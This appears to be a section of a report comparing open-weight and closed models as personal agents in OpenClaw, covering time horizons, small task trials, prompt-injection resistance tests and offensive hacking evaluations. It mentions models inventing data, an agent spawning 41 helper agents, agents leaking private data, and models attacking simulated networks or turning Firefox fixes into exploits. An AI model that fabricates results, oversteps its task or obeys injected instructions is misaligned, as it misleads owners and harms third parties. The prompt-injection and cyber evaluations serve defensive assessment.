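Researchers sometimes measure an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. Suppose the best closed models start with a horizon of H that doubles every D months, so that after t months it is H × 2^(t/D). If open-weight models follow the same curve L months later, their horizon is H × 2^((t−L)/D), which is 2^(−L/D) times that of the closed models.

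| Lag | Share if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Share if it doubles every 5.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% | 61% |
| 7 months | 30% | 43% |
| 12 months | 13% | 23% |

The slower doubling time comes from *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a study of hacking tasks, and covers models released since 2024. In the same study, the open-weight model GLM-5 is 5.7 months behind the best closed models. Those models had a horizon of just over three hours, so by the formula GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long, or about an hour and a half.

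These percentages are only illustrative. They assume that the doubling time is constant, that open-weight models stay on the same curve, and that a lag on an index carries over to long tasks. GLM-5.2's results cast doubt on the last assumption, because it lagged by nearly seven months on AISI's long attacks but four on the short tasks. Time horizons for hacking may also differ from those for managing email.

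How long the owner lets the agent work can matter more than the lag. Rerunning GPT-5.3 Codex's failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens raised its time horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that gain equals ten months of progress. Cheap models make large token budgets affordable, so an owner might make up for some of the lag by letting the agent run longer. Longer runs don't always help, though. GLM-5.2 stalled in AISI's simulated network despite a limit of 100 million tokens.

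Most errands people give a personal agent are short. Moving a dentist's appointment, for example, takes a person a few minutes, well within either horizon. Owners need an agent that succeeds at such tasks nearly every time, and a horizon defined by a 50% success rate is a poor measure of that reliability.

### Tests inside OpenClaw

An index tests models outside the software that hobbyists use. For a more direct comparison, rlerdorf (2026), in *OpenClaw Model Research*, gave 16 models the same four requests through OpenClaw in February. The models had to check whether flank steak was on sale nearby, find the next rocket launch, report the weather in a town in Florida, and name the capital of Denmark. For the first three they were supposed to find and run the right OpenClaw skill. A clean pass required a correct answer in a single message. Some of the results were:

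| Model | Kind | Clean passes out of 4 | Cost of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 4 | $0.176 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Closed | 4 | $0.020 |
| GLM-4.6 | Open-weight | 4 | $0.043 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | 3 | $0.041 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight | 3 | $0.006 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 1 | $0.058 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Open-weight | 1 | $0.051 |
| Devstral Small | Open-weight | 1 | $0.093 |

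The larger open-weight models did about as well as the closed ones. Haiku and MiniMax M2.5 got every answer right and lost marks only for sending extra messages. The smaller models failed more seriously. Two of them gave no answer to the steak question: gpt-oss-120b ran the right tools first, and Devstral Small started 41 helper agents. Devstral Small has one of the lowest prices per token in the test, but it used so many tokens that it cost more than twice as much as Kimi K2.5.

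rlerdorf couldn't get any model to work on their own computer. Two small ones chose the wrong tools, and one of them also made up information. A third, with 35 billion parameters, didn't fit on a 24 GB graphics card together with OpenClaw's system prompt of about 19,000 tokens. NVIDIA recommends models of roughly these sizes for home use, although the ones it suggests are newer.

The closed model GPT-5.3-Codex failed just as badly when rlerdorf connected to it through a ChatGPT Plus login, calling no tools and inventing its data, but it worked well through OpenRouter. OpenAI or OpenClaw may have fixed the fault by May, when the setup wizard was selecting this model for subscribers, but an owner who had this problem would have had a worse agent than one using Kimi.

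The trials are small, and rlerdorf appears to have scored each request only once. The scoring was also inconsistent. GLM-4.6 got a clean pass on the steak question although it listed a beefsteak tomato among the deals, while a smaller model probably missed one for the same mistake. None of the requests contained a hostile instruction or needed dozens of steps, so the trials can't show which model is safe to leave unattended.

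Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. They varied the personality file in four agents, the model in another four and the operating rules in most of the rest, and kept one agent on default settings. Personality had the largest effect on average post length, which ranged from 9 words for an agent told to speak rarely to 261 for one told to explain. Across the different models, the average ranged from 92 to 216 words.

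Wilson and colleagues measured style and choice of topic, not competence, with a single agent in each condition. Epoch lists the only Chinese model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through an API, so the study doesn't compare open-weight models with closed ones. It suggests that readers would struggle to guess an agent's model from its posts, because the owner's personality file can change the writing more than a different model would.

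WildClawBench may be a better test for this purpose. It has 60 realistic OpenClaw tasks in six categories, including ten on safety, such as noticing a leaked password or a malicious skill. *AgentDecarbonizer* (Yan, Li and Liu, 2026) ran all 60 tasks, but only with GPT-5.4, because it was a study of carbon emissions.

CAISI has tested resistance to prompt injection directly, though in its own simulated office rather than in OpenClaw. It hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, and chose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model. None of the 31 worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then developed new attacks against each model with an automated system. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American closed models. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it. The result supports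 OpenClaw's old advice to choose a closed model for hostile email, but it also shows that open-weight models vary widely in their resistance.

### Weaker than the frontier, stronger than GPT-4

A model can be far behind the frontier and still be very capable. GPT-4 scored 126 on Epoch's index at its release in March 2023. The old, free gpt-oss-120b scores 141, and that 15-point lead is almost twice the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026. The 50-step run that cost $10.50 on GPT-4 in 2023 would cost less than two cents on gpt-oss-120b at the prices rlerdorf recorded.

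AISI sees the lag as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model that exploits them. A downloaded model can be run without safeguards and can't be recalled. Some evidence suggests that defenders do have this time. In July 2026 UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, whereas the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

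One objection to focusing on the gap is that a model can trail the leader and still be capable enough to do harm. Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed model completed it in seven of ten. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. A real attack would be harder because the simulated network had no active defenders, but a small firm with poor security is no safer from Kimi K3 because a closed model performs better.

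Publishing a fix for a security flaw can also help attackers. Epoch reports that GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. Defenders who use their head start to repair software may therefore give attackers with open-weight models the information they need, unless users get the update quickly.

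Most of the harm personal agents caused in early 2026 took far less skill than this. The Kimi K2.5 agents in *Agents of Chaos* were leaking private data in February. Open-weight models can already make such mistakes, so their lag of a few months gives no protection against them.
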